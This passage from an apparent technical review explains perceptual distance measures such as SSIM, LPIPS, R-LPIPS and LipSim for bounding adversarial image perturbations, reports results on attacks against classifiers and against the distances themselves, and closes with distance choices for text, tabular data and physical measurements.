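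From their own inspection of the pictures, Hameed and György considered an SSIM of 0.7 enough to keep a CIFAR-10 picture recognisable, but they could still see changes in pictures scoring 0.95 or more. An SSIM limit was therefore better at excluding ruined pictures than at keeping changes invisible. SSIM also treats a small shift as a large change unless the pictures are first aligned, as they are in PASS.

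### LPIPS and the perceptual threat model

LPIPS compares what a neural network computes from two pictures. Each layer of an image network produces a grid of positions, and at each position it has a list of numbers, one per channel. Roughly speaking, one channel may respond to horizontal edges and another to a patch of fur. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compute the distance in three steps. They scale each list to length 1, divide the lists in each layer by the square root of the number of positions, and join everything into one long vector φ(x). The distance is

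d(x, x̃) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖₂.

With two channels, the list (3, 4) scales to (0.6, 0.8). If every response doubles to (6, 8), the scaled list stays the same, and so does the distance. If the responses swap to (4, 3), the scaled list is (0.8, 0.6), and this position contributes 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 to its layer's average. The squared distance is the sum of these averages over all layers. A change therefore counts as small if the network's channels respond in nearly the same proportions at nearly every position.

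The inventors of LPIPS also learned a weight for each channel from people's judgments of which of two distorted pictures looked closer to an original, giving more weight to channels that helped predict those judgments. Laidlaw and colleagues leave these weights out because the distance works well without them and leaving them out removes the need for a dataset of human judgments.

"Perceptual Adversarial Robustness" (Laidlaw et al., 2021) aims to limit attacks by how visible their changes are. It defines the perceptual threat model as all the changes that people cannot see, meaning those whose true perceptual distance is below some threshold, which may differ between images. Nobody can compute that distance, so the paper substitutes the LPIPS distance d. It calls an altered version x̃ of an image x adversarial if the classifier gets x̃ wrong and d(x, x̃) ≤ ε.

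Finding adversarial examples within a limit on perceptual distance is harder than under an L_p limit, because a neural network computes the distance. One attack repeatedly takes a short step, treating both the classifier and the distance as linear over that step, as PGD does for the loss alone. A stronger attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), follows Carlini and Wagner and subtracts a penalty, λ · max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε), from the attack's objective. The penalty is 0 when the distance d is within the limit ε and grows beyond it, and the attack adjusts λ until the result is within the limit.

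To test LPIPS against human judgment, the researchers showed online workers an original and an altered picture for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. Workers called identical pictures "different" only 4.1% of the time. LPIPS had a correlation of 0.94 with these answers, calculated from 21 averages, one for each attack at each strength. The correlation shows that LPIPS can be used to identify which attacks are generally more visible, but it doesn't measure how well LPIPS predicts whether someone will notice the change to a particular picture.

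The main result concerns attacks that a classifier was not trained on. Laidlaw and colleagues trained classifiers on ImageNet-100, a subset with every tenth ImageNet category, using either ordinary pictures or one type of attack. They then tested each classifier with five attacks, which they had made about equally visible using the workers' answers. The "JPEG" attack changes the numbers stored in a JPEG image file. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and "all five" counts only pictures on which every attack failed.

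| Attack in the test | Ordinary training | Trained on L_∞ attacks | Trained on L_2 attacks | Trained on LPIPS attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1 | 81.7 | 75.3 | 72.6 |
| L_∞ | 0.0 | 55.7 | 46.1 | 45.0 |
| L_2 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 41.0 | 37.7 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 10.8 | 56.6 | 53.0 |
| stAdv | 0.0 | 4.6 | 22.8 | 51.3 |
| Recolouring | 2.4 | 37.5 | 31.2 | 45.1 |
| All five | 0.0 | 0.5 | 12.3 | 32.5 |
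| LPA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.4 |

The classifier trained on LPIPS attacks was never the best against L_∞, L_2 or JPEG attacks, but it was not severely weak against any of the five attacks. Most of its advantage over L_2 training came against displacement and recolouring attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues' explanation is that attacks that are about equally visible have similar LPIPS sizes but very different L_p sizes, so an L_p budget large enough to cover them all would be too large for training to work.

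The last row shows that this classifier was far from robust under the distance used to train it. It was trained against a faster, less thorough version of LPA, and the full attack fooled it on nearly every picture. The gain was also smaller on CIFAR-10. A classifier trained directly on the strongest attack for each picture got 21.4% of answers right under all the attacks, while LPIPS training achieved 21.9% or 27.8%, depending on the network that computed the distance. LPIPS training took about a quarter of the time, but the version that reached 27.8% classified only 71.6% of unaltered pictures correctly.

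### Attacks on the distance

LPIPS uses a neural network to compare pictures, so small, directed changes can mislead it as they mislead a classifier. Ghildyal and Liu tested this on 12,227 sets of three pictures, each containing an original and two distorted copies. For every set, everyone asked had agreed on which copy looked closer to the original. Ghildyal and Liu perturbed that copy until LPIPS ranked it as further from the original than the other copy. Their version of PGD could change each pixel value by at most 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. They also used the one-pixel attack, which changed a single pixel of a 64 × 64 picture.

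| Measure | Agreed with people before the attack | Rankings reversed by PGD | Rankings reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_2 | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

The last two columns cover only the sets on which the measure had matched people's judgments. VGG is an image network, like AlexNet. DISTS is a learned distance that compares features summarised over the whole picture.

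A reversed ranking does not by itself show that a tiny change caused a large jump in distance, because any measure that varies smoothly will reverse if the two copies are almost equally far from the original. Even L_2, which is not thought to make such jumps, reversed its ranking on a quarter of the sets. But LPIPS reversed far more often than L_2, and with smaller perturbations on average. DISTS agreed with human judgments nearly as often as LPIPS and withstood PGD slightly better than L_2, so accuracy and stability do not always conflict.

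An attacker need not know which distance a system uses. Ghildyal and Liu kept 2,726 pictures on which stAdv had reversed the ranking given by LPIPS with AlexNet, added 20 steps of PGD, and tested the resulting pictures on other measures. The attack reversed 43% of the rankings that LPIPS with VGG had got right, 26% of those for SSIM and 12% of those for L_2. They checked by eye that the changes were invisible and assumed that people's rankings would stay the same.

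These attacks produce a picture that looks close to the original but has a large LPIPS distance from it. If a test uses LPIPS to limit the size of perturbations, it excludes such pictures, so a classifier can pass the test and still be vulnerable to a change that nobody would notice. The opposite error, a small distance for a visible change, would let damaged pictures count as adversarial examples, but reversed rankings are evidence only of the first error.

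Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, searched for L_∞ perturbations of at most 0.05 that made the LPIPS distance as large as possible. Nearly all the perturbed ImageNet-100 test pictures were more than 0.5 from their originals, a distance at which, by their reading of Laidlaw and colleagues, people can see the difference. They call the perturbations nearly imperceptible. But on a scale from 0 to 1, 0.05 is about 13 out of 255, and Redgrave and Czajka's participants detected more than 80% of changes at 8 out of 255. Some of these large distances may therefore reflect visible differences. A threshold of 0.5 also may not mean the same thing in *R-LPIPS* as in Laidlaw and colleagues' paper, because *R-LPIPS* adds up squared differences with learned weights, while Laidlaw and colleagues omit the weights and take a square root.

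The proposed remedy, R-LPIPS, learns the channel weights from perturbed pictures. It lost little accuracy on ordinary comparisons. For distortions produced by neural networks, PGD at 8/255 still lowered its agreement score with people from 83.0% to 75.2%, but this was a smaller drop than that of LPIPS, which fell from 83.5% to 70.0%.

The researchers then limited attacks by R-LPIPS and tried them on the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained. Switching from LPIPS to R-LPIPS lowered the stronger classifier's accuracy from 9.8% to 0.2% under LPA and from 26.6% to 4.3% under the step-by-step perceptual attack. Both budgets were 0.5, but R-LPIPS generally gives smaller values than LPIPS for the same change, so the R-LPIPS budget probably allows larger perturbations. The comparison would be fair only if perturbations at the two budgets were equally visible, which would have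 to be tested on people.

### Distances with a proof of stability

Retraining leaves open whether a better attack will fool the new distance too. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, avoid this by building a distance that provably cannot change quickly. They use a network f that is 1-Lipschitz, which means that changing the picture by an L_2 size of r moves the network's output by at most r. Every output has length 1, and the distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two outputs:

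d(x₁, x₂) = 1 − f(x₁)·f(x₂).

If an attacker adds δ to x₁, the distance changes by the inner product of f(x₁ + δ) − f(x₁) and f(x₂). The first vector has length at most ‖δ‖₂ and the second has length 1, so the distance changes by at most ‖δ‖₂.

The same reasoning certifies rankings. Suppose copy A is 0.10 from the original and copy B is 0.30 away, and the network's outputs for A and B are 0.8 apart. A is closer by 0.20, and a perturbation of the original can reduce this gap by at most 0.8 times the perturbation's L_2 size, so no perturbation smaller than 0.20/0.8 = 0.25 can reverse the ranking.

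Ghazanfari and colleagues trained LipSim to imitate DreamSim, a learned distance that combines three large image networks, and then adjusted LipSim using human judgments. The table shows how often each distance matched people's choice of copy when an attack altered the original picture.

| L_2 size of the attack | DreamSim | LipSim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 85.6% |
| 0.5 | 46.3% | 82.9% |
| 1.0 | 16.7% | 79.8% |
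| 2.0 | 0.9% | 72.2% |
| 3.0 | 0.9% | 61.8% |

A perturbation with an L_2 size of 1.0 changes a 224 × 224 colour photograph by a root mean square of less than one 8-bit step. Perturbations of that size produced an average DreamSim distance of about 0.6 from the original pictures, as large as the distance between photographs of different things, while LipSim distances stayed near 0.

LipSim loses ten points of agreement on unaltered pictures. The proofs also cover much less than one would expect from the table. A version of LipSim with 82.9% agreement had provably correct rankings for 66.4% of cases at an L_2 size of 0.14, and for 23.5% at 0.42. Training for larger certified margins raised those percentages but lowered agreement on unaltered pictures.

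The guarantee is also stated in L_2, the kind of measure that perceptual distances were meant to replace. LipSim distances lie between 0 and 2, so the general bound is uninformative for perturbations with an L_2 size of 2 or more. Shifting a full-height black-and-white edge by one pixel in a 224 × 224 colour photograph produces a perturbation of size about 26. The proof therefore limits how much faint noise can change the distance, but doesn't guarantee that a harmless shift will produce a small distance.

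Researchers have not settled on a replacement for L_p norms. The 2026 benchmark by Scionis and colleagues uses only norms. Shirian and colleagues, also in 2026, limit their attacks with L_1 and use learned distances only to describe the results. In the human tests in *SCOOTER* (2025), no measure reliably predicted people's ratings of unrestricted attacks.

### Text, tables and measurements

Pixel distances at least start from numbers that mean something. A text classifier usually stores each word as an arbitrary number, so word 1,000 need not resemble word 1,001. The usual substitute is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. A program computes it by comparing ever longer beginnings of the two texts. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i characters of one and the first j of the other, then

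D(i, j) = min(D(i − 1, j) + 1, D(i, j − 1) + 1, D(i − 1, j − 1) + c),

where c is 0 if the two latest characters match and 1 if they do not.

Edit distance works well for misspellings but has little to do with meaning. Changing "now available" to "not available" takes one edit and reverses the message. Replacing "film" with "movie" takes five, though the meaning stays almost the same. Attackers can instead replace whole words and count the replacements, but changing "good" to "bad" then counts the same as changing "good" to "fine". So they also need a rule for which replacements keep the meaning, such as a list of synonyms or a limit on the distance between word vectors, which represent words by the contexts they appear in. Opposites often appear in the same contexts, so their vectors can be close, and someone still has to check the result. Attacks on language-model prompts often have no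 original input to stay close to, because the attacker writes the whole prompt.

In a table, each column has its own unit, so the L_2 size of a change depends on the units chosen. Suppose a loan applicant can change a bank's decision either by earning 500 euros more a year or by closing one of two existing loans. With income in euros, the L_2 sizes are 500 and 1, so closing the loan is the smaller change. With income in thousands of euros, they are 0.5 and 1, and the order reverses. Dividing each column by its typical spread removes the dependence on units, but a better measure is the money or effort each change would take, which depends on who is trying to change the decision. Whether a person would notice the change hardly matters here. Some changes are impossible, since nobody can lower their age, and a monthly payment has to agree with the size and length of the loan. A search that ignores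 these constraints may report a minimal perturbation that no applicant could produce.

Physical measurements come with a natural scale, because experimenters usually estimate the uncertainty of each reading. If reading i changes by δ_i and has uncertainty σ_i, the size of the whole change is

χ² = (δ₁/σ₁)² + (δ₂/σ₂)² + … + (δₙ/σₙ)².

A change of 5 contributes 25 if the uncertainty is 1 but about 0.06 if it is 20, whereas the two changes count equally in L_2. When errors in different readings are correlated, the formula also has to include the correlations.

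The size of a minimal perturbation on this scale can be used to estimate how likely measurement error is to change the classifier's answer. Suppose a detector has 100 readings with independent, normally distributed errors, and the smallest perturbation that changes the answer has a χ² of 4. If the boundary is nearly flat, it lies two standard deviations away in the direction of that perturbation, and random error crosses it about 2.3% of the time. The rate is this low even though random errors have a χ² of about 100 on average. As with random noise on pictures, the errors are spread over many directions, and only their component towards the boundary matters. The calculation fails if the boundary curves sharply or if the stated uncertainties leave out a fault that affects every reading, such as a badly calibrated instrument.
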